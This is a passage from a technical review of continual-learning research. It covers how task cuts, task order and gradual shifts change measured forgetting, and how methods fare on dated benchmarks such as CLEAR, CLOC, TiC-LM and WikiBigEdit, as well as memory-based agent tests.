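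Recurrence also helps less reliably when the model has no correct answers to learn from, because a familiar image can reinforce an old mistake. Over twenty rounds, ETA's accuracy rose from 30.6% to 35.8% on Lim and colleagues' repeated corruptions but fell from 41.2% to 34.2% on the four other kinds of images.

An operator can limit both worn-out units and accumulated errors by starting each update from an earlier saved model, as OpenAI appears to have done with GPT-4o.

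## Experiments that change how the stream is divided, ordered and blended

A longer stream contains more data, so length is hard to study by itself. Other experiments keep the data largely the same and change where the task boundaries fall, which task comes first, and how suddenly one task replaces another.

Korte and colleagues explain the results of such experiments in terms of the stream, the task cut (how the stream is divided into tasks) and the learner. Terms such as "similarity" have a different meaning for each. In the stream, two articles may be similar as text. In the task cut, two tasks built from a news archive may overlap heavily if each covers a year and hardly at all if each covers a day. For the learner, the similarity of two tasks depends on the features the network has already learned. Moving a boundary between tasks leaves the stream unchanged, but reordering the tasks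 creates a different stream.

### Why moving a boundary changes the score

Suppose a model goes through four weeks of data once, updating its weights after each item, and nothing in its training depends on task boundaries. An experimenter who divides the data afterwards can't change the model's weights or its error on any item. Forgetting is different, because it compares accuracy at the ends of tasks. Here is an invented example with four weeks of equal size:

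| | Test on week 1 | Test on week 2 | Test on week 3 | Test on week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After week 1 | 0.90 | – | – | – |
| After week 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | – | – |
| After week 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | – |
| After week 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

With weekly tasks, accuracy on each of the first three falls from 0.90 to 0.70, so forgetting is 0.20. With two-week tasks, the first measurement comes after week 2, when accuracy on the first task is already (0.70 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.80. It then falls to 0.70, so forgetting is only 0.10. Final average accuracy is 0.75 in both cases.

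Korte and colleagues predict this pattern but don't test it. They also point out that many methods use task boundaries. For example, elastic weight consolidation and Learning without Forgetting both record what to protect when each task ends, so moving a boundary changes the training as well as the score. Korte and colleagues cite work by Prabhu and colleagues in which methods that learn extra inputs for a pretrained model failed as the number of classes per task fell to one.

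### A toy stream with changing answers

In their own experiments, Korte and colleagues used a small "teacher" network whose weights move along a smooth path. A "student" network with about 18,000 weights learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs. They divided the path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks and split 10,000 training examples equally among them. They trained the student on each task's examples ten times and, after the last task, tested it on every task.

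With the path divided more finely, the student's error was higher on the parts least like the final task and lower on those most like it, even if the student had trained on them much earlier. Reversing the order of the 50 tasks reversed the pattern of errors along the path, and shuffling them removed any link between a task's position on the path and how well the student retained it. Moving the teacher further along the path raised the overall error.

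Dividing the path more finely also changed the data, because each task uses the teacher's weights at one point on the path, and a stream of 50 tasks uses different points from a stream of 5. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of moving the boundaries.

The inputs always come from the same distribution, so all the change in this stream is class drift. Since the student does not receive the task's identity with each input, no student could match all 50 teachers, and some of the measured forgetting is unavoidable.

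### Real data with different cuts

Filat and colleagues divided the Czech network traffic described earlier into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days, giving roughly 31, 9 or 6 tasks. A small transformer received two days of traffic and predicted the average connection duration for the next ten minutes at each of 100 addresses.

Each cell below gives the results for 9-, 30- and 44-day tasks, in that order, with errors multiplied by 1,000. Positive backward transfer means later training reduced the error on earlier tasks.

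| Method | Mean squared error | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 12.58 / 10.58 / 30.38 | 0.08 / 0.11 / 5.71 | 0.36 / 0.10 / −5.65 |
| Replay | 13.04 / 10.88 / 30.88 | 0.20 / −0.01 / 2.15 | 1.67 / 0.45 / −1.95 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.43 / 10.77 / 26.95 | −0.03 / −0.01 / −0.27 | 0.60 / 0.11 / 0.75 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 12.57 / 10.52 / 27.04 | 0.07 / 0.10 / −0.54 | 0.89 / 0.21 / 0.62 |

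Elastic weight consolidation has the highest error with 9-day tasks and the lowest with 44-day tasks. Replay has the best backward transfer at 9 and 30 days, but its transfer is negative at 44 days. Plain training seems to forget almost nothing with shorter tasks, but it forgets more than any other method with 44-day tasks.

Error sizes aren't strictly comparable between cuts, because Filat and colleagues divided the values in each task by the largest value in that task's training data. Rankings within a cut avoid this problem, but some changes in rank could be noise, because the four methods are within 7% of each other at 9 and 30 days and the paper doesn't report variation between repeated runs. The gap at 44 days between plain training and the two methods that protect old learning is less likely to be noise, because it is more than 10% of the error.

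Dividing the stream differently also changes the results of plain training, even though it makes no deliberate use of task boundaries. The model trains on each task's data repeatedly until it stops improving, so the boundaries determine which data it trains on together.

Filat and colleagues also propose a check that needs no training. They move each boundary by up to a day and measure how much the pattern of differences between tasks changes. The pattern changed least for the 44-day cut, by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.12 for the 9-day cut. But the 44-day cut also produced by far the highest errors and the largest gaps between methods, so a cut that passes this check can still give unusual results.

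Jhajj and Lin (2025), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Knowledge Graph Continual Learning*, compared two ways of splitting 272,115 facts into four tasks. In one, each task contained about 59 of the 237 kinds of relation between entities. In the other, they divided the facts at random, so most relations appeared in several tasks. Forgetting is the fall in a score for ranking the right answer highly:

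| Split | Plain sequential | Elastic weight consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| By relation | 12.62% | 6.85% |
| At random | 2.81% | 5.08% |

Plain training forgot 9.8 percentage points more when the facts were split by relation than when they were split at random. Elastic weight consolidation nearly halved forgetting on the relation split but increased it by about 80% on the random one. Jhajj and Lin take the smaller gap in the right-hand column as a sign that good methods generalise across splits, but this method helped on only one of them. Their experiment covers one small model and one dataset, and the random split changes the order of the facts as well as the boundaries.

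### Abrupt and gradual change

The tests that revealed loss of plasticity switch tasks abruptly. Liu and Mou's *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* tests how much of the loss comes from this abruptness by blending each task into the next in about 50 small steps. One method gradually replaces old examples with new ones. Another averages the old and new versions of each image, giving the new one more and more weight. A third gradually changes each label into an even spread over all possible labels, and then into the new label.

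| Test | Abrupt switches | Blended switches |
|---|---|---|
| Images with new random labels in each task | On MNIST, training accuracy falls from 100% to chance within 50 tasks | Accuracy stays high, with a small loss after task 35 |
| Random text to memorise | Training score declines | Best of the methods compared |
| Characters with rearranged pixels | Test accuracy falls by about 10% over 100 tasks | Highest accuracy at the end, by a small margin |
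| A letter cipher with a new key in each task | Test score falls to 20% after 50 tasks | Score stays high, level with the best existing remedy |

Blending tasks in more steps worked better. With abrupt switches, accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 tasks on MNIST and 12 on the cipher. Switching in two steps helped somewhat, and switching in 50 kept performance nearly perfect. On the two larger image datasets, L2 regularisation without blending also kept training accuracy near 100%.

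Liu and Mou explain the benefit by picturing the loss as a landscape over all possible weights. After training, the weights lie at the bottom of a basin. An abrupt switch creates a new landscape, in which the weights may be stuck in a poor basin. A small change moves the old basin only slightly, so the weights stay inside it and training takes them to its new lowest point. Many such steps can add up to a large change.

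Their proof assumes that each small change only stretches or turns the landscape slightly, so that $f_{\text{new}}(w) = f_{\text{old}}(Ww)$ for a matrix $W$ close to the identity. The lowest point of the new basin is then exactly as low as before. The proof therefore assumes that a good solution to the next task is always nearby, but whether this is true of a real stream is much of what we would want to know.

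Fading the labels could also work partly as a reset, because halfway through each transition every image has the same target and the network has to erase the old labels completely. In that case, not all the benefit would come from gradual change. Replacing examples gradually has no such phase, and it also preserved plasticity. But the language models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained on a constant mixture of languages still lost some plasticity, so avoiding abrupt switches isn't always enough to preserve it.

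Liu and Mou never retested old tasks, but *DRIFT* (2026), a benchmark built on graph data, also measures retention. Nearly all methods were more accurate over the course of the stream when neighbouring tasks overlapped heavily than when they barely overlapped, but replay's forgetting rose from 37.6% to 48.0%. The paper suggests that mixed batches act as rehearsal but give the model a weaker signal about each task. Gradual change may therefore help a model learn new material while making it forget more of what it learned before.

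Abrupt switches can also cause temporary damage that doesn't show in scores taken at the end of a task. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a "stability gap", a drop in accuracy on earlier tasks during the first updates after a switch. The model may later recover some of the lost accuracy. The paper reports that gradually raising the weight of new examples from zero helps control this drop.

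### When similar tasks interfere

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu obtained two results that seem to contradict each other. A network that had learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as ships and trucks, forgot less after learning two more objects than after learning two animals. Another network learned two animals and two objects together, then two new objects, and its accuracy fell more on the old objects than on the old animals.

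They attribute the difference to whether each network had to distinguish animals from objects. The first did not, so it used many of the same features for both. The second had learned to separate them, so training on objects left the animal features mostly unchanged.

For a network whose features are frozen, training on the new task changes the output for an old image $x$ by

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_{x'} \Theta(x,x')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')} .$$

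The sum runs over the new task's images $x'$, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\Theta(x,x')$ measures how much the features of the two images overlap. The last factor is the correction for $x'$ given by the loss. As with the two linear tasks described earlier, forgetting is worst at intermediate similarity, here because the tasks share features but need different outputs. Ramasesh and colleagues confirmed this by mixing the old task's images and labels with the new task's in varying proportions. Forgetting peaked at intermediate mixtures.

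Another of their tests looks more like deployment. A network learned six broad categories, and then the species in two of them changed, for example from foxes and porcupines to possums and raccoons. Among the four categories that hadn't changed, performance fell most on large carnivores.

A result from Korte and colleagues' toy stream also fits the explanation. Changing only the teacher's output layer, which keeps its features but changes the answers, caused more forgetting than changing its other layers.

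Forgetting doesn't always peak at intermediate similarity. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) finds this peak in linear models with enough spare weights. In models with barely enough weights to fit the data, the most dissimilar tasks cause the most forgetting. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds no statistically significant independent effect of similarity. The effect seems to depend on how difficult the tasks are.

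### The order of tasks

In a 2022 study of image classification, Bell and Lawrence found that networks did significantly better when neighbouring tasks differed as much as possible than when the order was random or neighbouring tasks differed as little as possible. They had expected networks to do best when each task resembled the one before.

In *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, Li and Hiratani (2025) derive the same rule for a simplified linear model. They also derive a second rule, that the least typical tasks should come first and the most typical last. Intuitively, when similar tasks are far apart, the later one can refresh what the network learned from the earlier one. The last task has the most influence on the final weights, so it should resemble the others. They estimated similarity by training a network on one task and testing it on another, and both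 rules improved accuracy on three image datasets. The method needs data from every task in advance, which the operator of a live stream doesn't have.

The advice can depend on the cut. Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, derive an upper limit on forgetting for a model that sees each example once. For one class of losses, the best order depends on

$$q = 4(1-\gamma\mu)^n,$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate, $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the loss and $n$ is the number of examples per task. The limit favours keeping similar tasks apart if $q$ is below 1 and putting them together otherwise. If $\gamma\mu$ is 0.01, the advice changes at about 138 examples, so dividing the same data into smaller tasks could reverse it. The factor of 4 comes from the method of proof, however, so the formula can't predict where a real network would change over.

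*Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar pattern in language models. When models trained on many text domains in order of similarity, later training never improved average performance on earlier domains. It helped with recent domains, but the benefit faded for those further back in the sequence. When the domains came in random order, later training did improve performance on earlier ones. This fits Evron and colleagues' warning about benchmarks that present their tasks in random order.

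Difficulty matters too. *GRID* (2025) finds less forgetting on long sequences of text tasks when the hard tasks come first.

### From toy networks to large models

The effect in the four-week example comes from arithmetic, so it applies to a model of any size. We can't tell how much the other effects matter from a network with 18,000 weights or a single traffic dataset. These small experiments can disprove the assumption that arrangement is harmless, but they don't provide a correction for other streams.

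A few results on task order come from much larger models. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four datasets in two orders, differing only in whether a reading-comprehension dataset came last or second. When it came last, average task scores were 48.4 for O-LoRA, which gives each task separate directions in weight space, 47.3 for elastic weight consolidation and 45.9 for a baseline that selects training examples at random. When it came second, the ranking reversed, with O-LoRA at 49.2, elastic weight consolidation at 50.7 and the random baseline at 51.6. *TRACE* (2026), a fine-tuning method unrelated to the benchmark of the same name, had average scores ranging from 53.04 to at least 58.90 across six orders of three tasks. Differences this large could easily change which method ranks first in a comparison.

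Mixing also matters at this scale. Korte and colleagues cite experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) in which continued pretraining of a language model matched full retraining when the new text arrived as a mixture of domains, but worked poorly when the same text arrived one domain at a time. An operator who can wait and shuffle several weeks of data before each update may therefore avoid some of the problem.

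A badly arranged stream may also harm large models less. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) examined general models further pretrained on code or mathematics. It found low to moderate forgetting, and less in larger models, though the mathematics models forgot significantly more than the others. It didn't vary how the data was ordered or divided, so it can't show whether larger models are also less sensitive to these choices.

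## Tests on dated real-world data

In the experiments above, researchers chose the order of the data. Photographs, web pages and database edits come with dates, so researchers can instead present them in the order people created them and test each model on the data that came next.

### A decade of photographs

*The CLEAR Benchmark* uses photographs that people uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014, sorted into 11 consecutive periods of about 700,000 images each. The first period has no labels. Each of the other ten has 3,300 labelled images in 11 classes. Ten of the classes are subjects whose appearance changed over the decade, such as computers, dresses and cosplay, and the last is for everything else. The classes stay the same throughout, so this is domain-incremental learning.

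Researchers usually test a model on held-out images from the same period as its training data, but a deployed model has to classify images from the next period. On CLEAR, testing on the next period lowered accuracy by about two percentage points for most methods. One model trained only on the first labelled period scored about 90% on that period and 82% on the last, so the drift is real but fairly gentle. The labelled images may understate the drift because CLEAR's designers selected them using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They kept the 0.1% of images that best fitted each description, which might have excluded unusual new designs.

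The table gives percentage accuracy on the next period. Methods that store old images could keep 3,300 of them, the number in one period.

| Method | Network trained from scratch | Linear layer on pretrained features |
|---|---|---|
| GDumb | 67.4 | 85.8 |
| Training on a random sample of all past images | 71.6 | 89.4 |
| Training mostly on the newest images | 77.2 | 91.1 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 77.1 | 91.1 |
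| Replay | 78.1 | 91.4 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 78.8 | 91.2 |

GDumb matched many specialised methods on the standard sequences but comes last here, probably because retraining from scratch discards useful earlier learning when the data change smoothly. Training mostly on the newest images is close to plain sequential training, and the best method for reducing forgetting beats it by only 1.6 points. Elastic weight consolidation failed on Split MNIST when the model had to choose among all ten digits, but it performs fairly well here, probably because every class keeps returning.

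The choice of features matters far more than the choice of method. For the right-hand column, the designers trained a network on the unlabelled first period, froze it, and let each method adjust only a final linear layer. Every score in that column is higher than every score in the other. The frozen network is also larger than the one trained from scratch, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. The pretraining used only photographs from before the labelled stream, so it gave the network no information from the future.

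Cai, Sener and Koltun introduced CLOC in *Online Continual Learning with Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021). They criticised the usual tests for letting a model train on each new task without a time limit. CLOC is instead a single continuous stream of about 39 million photographs, and the model must guess where each one was taken. According to *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024), even a model trained in the ordinary way on shuffled data locates only 10% to 20% of held-out photographs correctly.

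### A classifier that ignores the photograph

People often upload many photographs from the same trip. A short stretch of a photograph stream might have these labels:

Paris, Paris, Paris, Paris, Rome, Rome, Rome, Rome, Lima, Lima, Lima, Lima

A classifier that always repeats the previous label, without using the images, gets 9 of the 12 right, an online accuracy of 75%. It misses only the first photograph from each city.

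Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, tested such a "blind" classifier, which predicts the most common of the last few labels. It reached 17% accuracy on CLOC using the last ten labels. It reached 50% using only the last label on CGLM, a dated stream of landmark photographs with 10,788 classes.

To test whether neural networks can exploit the same pattern, they built one designed to do so, called OverAdapt. It keeps a pretrained network fixed and trains only the last layer, always on the most recent photographs. They also measured retention, the final model's accuracy on held-out photographs from the whole stream. All figures are in percent.

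| Training | Online accuracy, CGLM | Online accuracy, CLOC | Retention, CGLM | Retention, CLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, newest photographs (OverAdapt) | 82 | 27 | 5 | 1 |
| Whole network, newest photographs | 78 | 24 | 7 | 1 |
| Whole network, random stored photographs | 34 | 14 | 42 | 18 |

OverAdapt has more than twice the online accuracy of the network in the bottom row on CGLM, but has forgotten nearly everything.

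The correction is to test the model on photographs from slightly further ahead. If $f_t$ is the model after $t$ items, then for $n$ tested items

$$\text{near-future accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} \mathbf{1}[f_t(x_{t+1+S}) = y_{t+1+S}].$$

When $S = 0$, this measure is the same as online accuracy. When $S = 3$ in the invented sequence, the repeating classifier uses the label of one photograph to predict the label of the photograph four places later, and it gets all eight predictions wrong. A model that actually recognised half of the cities would still score about 50%.

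Hammoud and colleagues set $S$ to the smallest value at which the blind classifier did no better than chance. That value was 256 photographs for CGLM and 16,384 for CLOC. If CLOC spans the same decade as the Flickr collection it comes from, 16,384 photographs is about a day and a half of uploads on average, so the test still rewards fairly quick adaptation. The shift has the same effect as receiving labels $S$ items late, which makes the test more realistic for many deployed systems.

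The ranking reversed under the new measure. Networks trained only on the newest photographs scored about 70 points lower on CGLM, while those trained on random stored photographs scored about the same as before and clearly led. Hammoud and colleagues conclude that good retention and good adaptation go together, and that much of the apparent trade-off between them came from the flawed measure.

Repeating the last location is sometimes sensible, as when a photo service has just been given the location of one holiday picture and has to guess the location of the next. But a trivial rule can do this, so a high score is weak evidence that a network has learned to recognise places.

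The original CLOC test was less exposed to this problem because Cai and colleagues filtered out some of the short-term correlations before scoring. Several later papers dropped the filter, including *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning*. That paper reports almost double the best earlier accuracy on CLOC, both with fixed pretrained features and with a network trained from scratch. A transformer can take recent examples and their labels as input, so some of this gain may come from repeated locations.

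### A stream that does not wait

Most tests pause the stream while a model trains, but Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023) keep it running in *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*. In their test on CLOC, 128 photographs arrive at each step, and plain replay, which trains on them together with 128 stored ones, just keeps up. A method that needs three times as much computation can update its model only at every third step. It never trains on the photographs that arrive in between and has to make predictions for them with an outdated model.

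These are the online accuracies, in percent, with 40,000 stored photographs:

| Method | What it adds to replay | Relative cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Nothing | 1 | 20.3 |
| ACE | Separate treatment of new and stored images in the loss | 1 | 19.4 |
| Learning without Forgetting | Distillation | 1.3 | 18.7 |
| RWalk | A penalty on changing important weights | 2 | 16.1 |
| PoLRS | Three copies of the model, to adjust the learning rate | 3 | 13.6 |
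| MIR | A search for the most useful stored images to replay | 2.5 | 11.9 |
| GSS | A search for a varied set of images to store | 6 | 9.1 |

The ranking roughly follows cost. PoLRS was designed for CLOC, yet it comes fifth, well behind the much older Learning without Forgetting.

The blind classifier's 17% would beat four of the seven methods, though not plain replay. The comparison somewhat favors the blind classifier, because it seems to have received each label before predicting the next photograph, while the networks received labels 128 at a time.

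Much of the difference between methods comes from the slower ones falling behind the stream. Ghunaim and colleagues slowed replay down so that it skipped as many photographs as each rival and spent the extra time training on the ones it received. Replay still beat every rival, but by at most 3.5 points. At full speed, it beat GSS by 11 points.

An operator could also buy more hardware so that the slower methods keep up, and RWalk then overtakes ordinary replay. But replay could use the extra hardware too. When Ghunaim and colleagues trained it on more stored photographs at each step, it beat every other method they tested, leading PoLRS by 9.5 points, MIR by 11 and GSS by 17. A test that didn't limit each method's computation would have made RWalk look like an improvement.

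These figures are online accuracies, so they have the flaw that Hammoud and colleagues identified. A model that is updated late also can't exploit repeated locations, so the figures probably overstate the harm of delay. But the evidence for methods that use little compute doesn't come from this measure alone. When Hammoud and colleagues allowed only one model update per batch and scored near-future accuracy, the best method on CGLM compared each photograph's fixed features with those of stored photographs and copied the label of the closest matches, without training a network.

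### Equal computing and unlimited storage

In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) gave every method the same amount of computation at each step and let it keep all past data. They divided CGLM into 20 steps of about 29,000 photographs. At each step, the simplest method made 100 updates on batches of 1,500 photographs, drawn from all those stored so far with equal numbers from each class. By the last step, this training could cover only about a quarter of the stored photographs, so limited computation restricts what a model can revisit even when all the data is kept.

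Distillation also has to run the old network on each batch, so it got 67 updates instead of 100. Of the two distillation methods reported in most detail, the better one averaged 26.4% accuracy over the stream, compared with 35.7% for simple sampling. More sophisticated methods of choosing training examples also did worse than simple sampling, because the selection used half the budget. The accuracy figures come from a separate test set covering all the classes seen so far, so repeated labels in the stream can't inflate them.

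The gap between distillation and simple sampling shrank with more updates per step. Distillation finished 11.4 points behind with 40 updates and 3.9 points behind with 400. This helps explain why distillation could come out slightly ahead on CLEAR, where the datasets are small and methods could train on each period repeatedly.

Prabhu and colleagues ran the same comparison on ImageNet photographs, which they either shuffled or introduced class by class. Distillation was only about one point behind either way. The small gap may be due more to the larger budget of 400 updates per step than to the lack of dates in the data, so it isn't good evidence that real drift harms distillation in particular.

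Prabhu and colleagues also divided the CGLM stream into 50 and 200 steps while keeping total computation fixed, and simple sampling still performed best. Earlier work had found that method rankings change drastically with the number of steps. They attribute the difference to the earlier work not holding total computation constant, so that more steps also meant more training.

Strong pretraining helped here too. Training only the last layer of a network pretrained on a billion Instagram images beat training all of a network pretrained on ImageNet by 8 points on average.

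### Eleven years of web pages

For language models, the largest test of this kind is *TiC-LM*, which uses 114 releases of Common Crawl from May 2013 to July 2024. Its main experiments train models with 3 billion parameters. Each model first trains on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then on an equal share of the remaining budget in each later month. With a total budget of 440 billion tokens, that share is about 2.9 billion tokens.

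A dated test can easily leak information from the future, so the researchers removed duplicate pages only within each month. They left out a standard quality filter because its developers had trained it on data from all the months, and they tuned each method's settings on only the first ten months.

Replay mixes old months into each new one. If month $t$ has a budget of $B$ tokens and a share $\alpha$ goes to new text, each earlier month contributes

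$$\frac{1-\alpha}{t-1}\,B\ \text{tokens}.$$

One version always sets $\alpha$ to one half. Another treats all months equally by setting $\alpha = 1/t$, so the share of new text shrinks each month. By the last month, new text makes up under 1% of the training data, or about 26 million tokens.

The learning rate also affects forgetting. The basic schedule raises it at the start of each month and then lowers it, with the same peak every time. The best peak was a thirtieth of the peak used in initial training. A "decaying" schedule lowers the peak from month to month, so later updates change the model less.

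The alternative to continual training is to retrain from scratch. The researchers trained seven models this way, roughly one every two years, and always used the latest one available. Training them took 1.16 trillion tokens in total, 2.6 times as many as training one model continually.

The table compares each approach with a single model trained on all the months together. Each number is the difference in log-perplexity, so 0.08 means a perplexity about 8% higher, and lower is better.

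| Method | Older months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| No replay, decaying schedule | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
| Replay, all months equal | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Replay, half new text | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Replay, half new text, decaying schedule | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
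| Seven models trained from scratch | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Training on half new and half replayed text with a decaying schedule nearly matches the retrained models on older months and beats them on current and later ones. Learning without Forgetting makes no difference to three decimal places. Elastic weight consolidation reduces forgetting about as much as the decaying schedule but does worse on new text. Unlike the schedule, Learning without Forgetting and elastic weight consolidation need extra computation, which the token budget doesn't include, so the comparison favors them.

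Treating all months equally in training works less well than it did in an earlier image test that had a tenth as many steps. On a long stream, equal treatment leaves too little training for the newest period.

The 2.6-fold saving depends on how often the operator needs a new model. The last of the seven retrained models used 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continually trained model, so someone who only wanted one good model in July 2024 would have done better to train it from scratch. Continual training is worthwhile if people use the model throughout those 11 years, because it provides a new version every month. The retrained models can be up to two years out of date, which is probably why they do worse on current text.

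Replay is also more useful for some subjects than for others. The next table gives the results for the current month in four technical areas, measured in the same way and without the decaying schedule.

| Subject | No replay | Replay, half new text | Replay, all months equal | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow programming answers | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |
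| Mathematics answers | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |

A single replay share for the whole web is a compromise, because old pages are more useful for some subjects than for others. The programming library PyTorch came out in 2016, so replaying pages from 2013 uses up training that could have gone to pages about it. Text about NumPy, a much older library, is most prominent in the earlier crawls, and models without replay gradually forgot it. Mathematics changes slowly, so old pages about it remain useful. *TiC-LM* suggests adaptive shares as a next step.

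On 22 general tests of knowledge and language understanding, the continually trained models also scored slightly below the model retrained on all the months. The best of them averaged 50.1, compared with 50.6 for the retrained model. It's unclear whether the gap comes from the order of the data or the large share of training on 2013 text. A model that started from the same 2013 version and then trained on all the other months at once scored 49.9, which suggests the starting point explains at least part of the gap.

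### Half a million changed facts

An operator who only wants to correct facts might prefer not to train on whole web pages. Thede and colleagues compared several ways of correcting facts in five language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using WikiBigEdit, their stream of Wikidata questions. Before any updates, the models answered about 82% of the questions incorrectly.

The editing methods ROME, R-ROME and MEMIT change specific weights so that the model gives a new answer. WISE keeps its changes in separate weight matrices and selects among them when a question arrives. LoRA, a general fine-tuning method, trains a small set of added weights, here with ten passes over each of the eight time steps. A variant called merging blends the newly trained weights with the previous ones after every step. The retrieval system stores all the questions and answers and puts the two closest matches in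 the model's context.

| Method | Accuracy as updates accumulate |
|---|---|
| ROME, R-ROME, MEMIT | Collapses within a few hundred edits |
| WISE | Improves at first, then returns to its pre-edit level within 10,000 edits |
| LoRA | Does well for about 100,000 edits, then declines to its pre-edit level or below |
| LoRA with merging | Behind plain LoRA at first, ahead of it after about 100,000 edits |
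| Retrieval | Nearly perfect on the stored questions throughout |

The version of LoRA that does better at first falls behind the other after roughly three of the eight steps. A test with 20,000 edits, about the size of the largest earlier benchmarks for these methods, would have favoured the version that later fails. With merging, learning new facts seemed to improve the model's answers about some earlier ones.

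The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the editing methods. LoRA learns tens of thousands of facts together at each step, while the editing methods seem to have received them in a long sequence of separate updates. Their designers intended them to work this way, but it means errors can build up over many more updates. Thede and colleagues also tested only methods published by 2024, so newer ones may keep working through more updates.

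Retrieval's near-perfect score is inflated because the system has stored the exact test questions. Its accuracy dropped to 78.6% when the questions were reworded, and to 66.2% when they were phrased in the style of a character such as a pirate or a detective. Accuracy on these rephrased questions also fell for older facts as the store grew, because similar but irrelevant entries interfered. So retrieval can show something like forgetting even though it never deletes entries or changes weights.

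Retrieval also did poorly on questions that combine two facts. For example, to answer "Who makes the product that podcasts are named after?", the system has to find that the name comes from the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. The second fact is hard to look up because the question never mentions the iPod. The system found both facts for only about 10% of such questions, and even then the models rarely combined them. Retrieval barely improved on the original models for these questions. It also took up to twice as long to answer.

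### When storage is limited

These tests differ in how much old data a method could keep and in how they controlled computation.

| Test | Old data available | Control on computing |
|---|---|---|
| *The CLEAR Benchmark* | 3,300 images | Roughly equal training time |
| Ghunaim and colleagues on CLOC | 10,000 to 40,000 photographs | Slow methods miss data |
| Hammoud and colleagues on CLOC and CGLM | Everything | Equal |
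| Prabhu and colleagues on CGLM | Everything | Equal |
| *TiC-LM* | Everything | Equal number of tokens |
| Thede and colleagues | Everything for retrieval | None |

Plain replay does well whether storage is tight or unlimited. In the real-time CLOC test, it had the highest accuracy with at most 40,000 stored photographs, about 0.1% of the stream. Cutting the store to 10,000 lowered its accuracy by only 2.2 points and didn't change the ranking. The elaborate methods for choosing which examples to store or replay were designed for small memories, but they did worse than plain replay even there, because the benefit of their extra computation didn't make up for the time it took.

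Operators who can't keep old data can't use replay, so distillation and weight penalties are still worth considering for them, though the evidence for these methods is modest. On CLEAR, distillation slightly beat replay without storing any images, but in *TiC-LM* it didn't help. Lowering the learning rate and merging also need no old data, and both reduced forgetting with little downside, so an operator under a strict deletion rule could reasonably try these two first.

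## Tests of language-model systems that learn as they work

The retrieval system in Thede and colleagues' test stored half a million facts without changing the model's weights. Many language-model agents also learn without weight changes. They keep a record of earlier work in their context, or write notes to a separate memory, and consult it during later tasks. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), three versions of an agent with frozen weights, two with memory and one without, attempted the same 97 tasks four times. Each version solved between 5 and 9 tasks on the first attempt. On later attempts, the versions with memory solved more, while the version without memory solved about as many as before.

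Such a system keeps the skills in its weights, but it can still fail to benefit from experience. A note may be wrong or out of date, the system may fail to retrieve it when needed, or the model may read it but not use it. So the most useful comparison is between the same system with and without its accumulated experience.

### Measuring what experience adds

*Continual Learning Bench*, released in June 2026, applies this comparison to six sequences of work: fixing bugs, querying a database, monitoring radio signals, estimating patients' survival, forecasting furniture sales and playing poker. Each sequence has to meet three conditions. The system must start well below the maximum score. The items must share hidden structure that a model can't know from its original training, such as the layout of a database. Earlier items must provide information that helps with later ones.

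The designers argue that these conditions rule out stringing questions from existing tests into a sequence. Such questions are usually diverse and independent, so a stronger model scores higher without learning anything from earlier ones. One of the six sequences does reuse problems from an existing test, SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems. But the sequence's 19 bug reports come from just two software projects, so what an agent learns about a project's files can help it fix later bugs.

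In the database sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and reviews, such as how many verified purchases there are in electronics. The columns have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries that the agent used, and a wrong answer scores 0.

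After question 20, the database changes. One table gets a new name, some dates move into separate year and month columns, and a new column holds updated electronics prices. The price change is probably the hardest to notice because the old price column stays in place. An agent relying on its notes can still query that column without an error, but the prices are out of date.

If $r_{\text{stateful}}$ is a system's average reward with its experience, $r_{\text{stateless}}$ its average when it starts every item afresh, and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible average, then

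$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{stateful}} - r_{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{stateless}}}.$$

For example, the coding agent Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.551 on the database questions with its experience and 0.205 without it. The maximum is 1, so its gain is 0.346 out of a possible 0.795, or about 44%. A separate reward score compares every system with the same reference, the model GPT-5.4 without memory.

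A system can get a high gain partly because it does badly without its memory. The designers also ran each stateless version only once, so the published error ranges leave out the variation between stateless runs.

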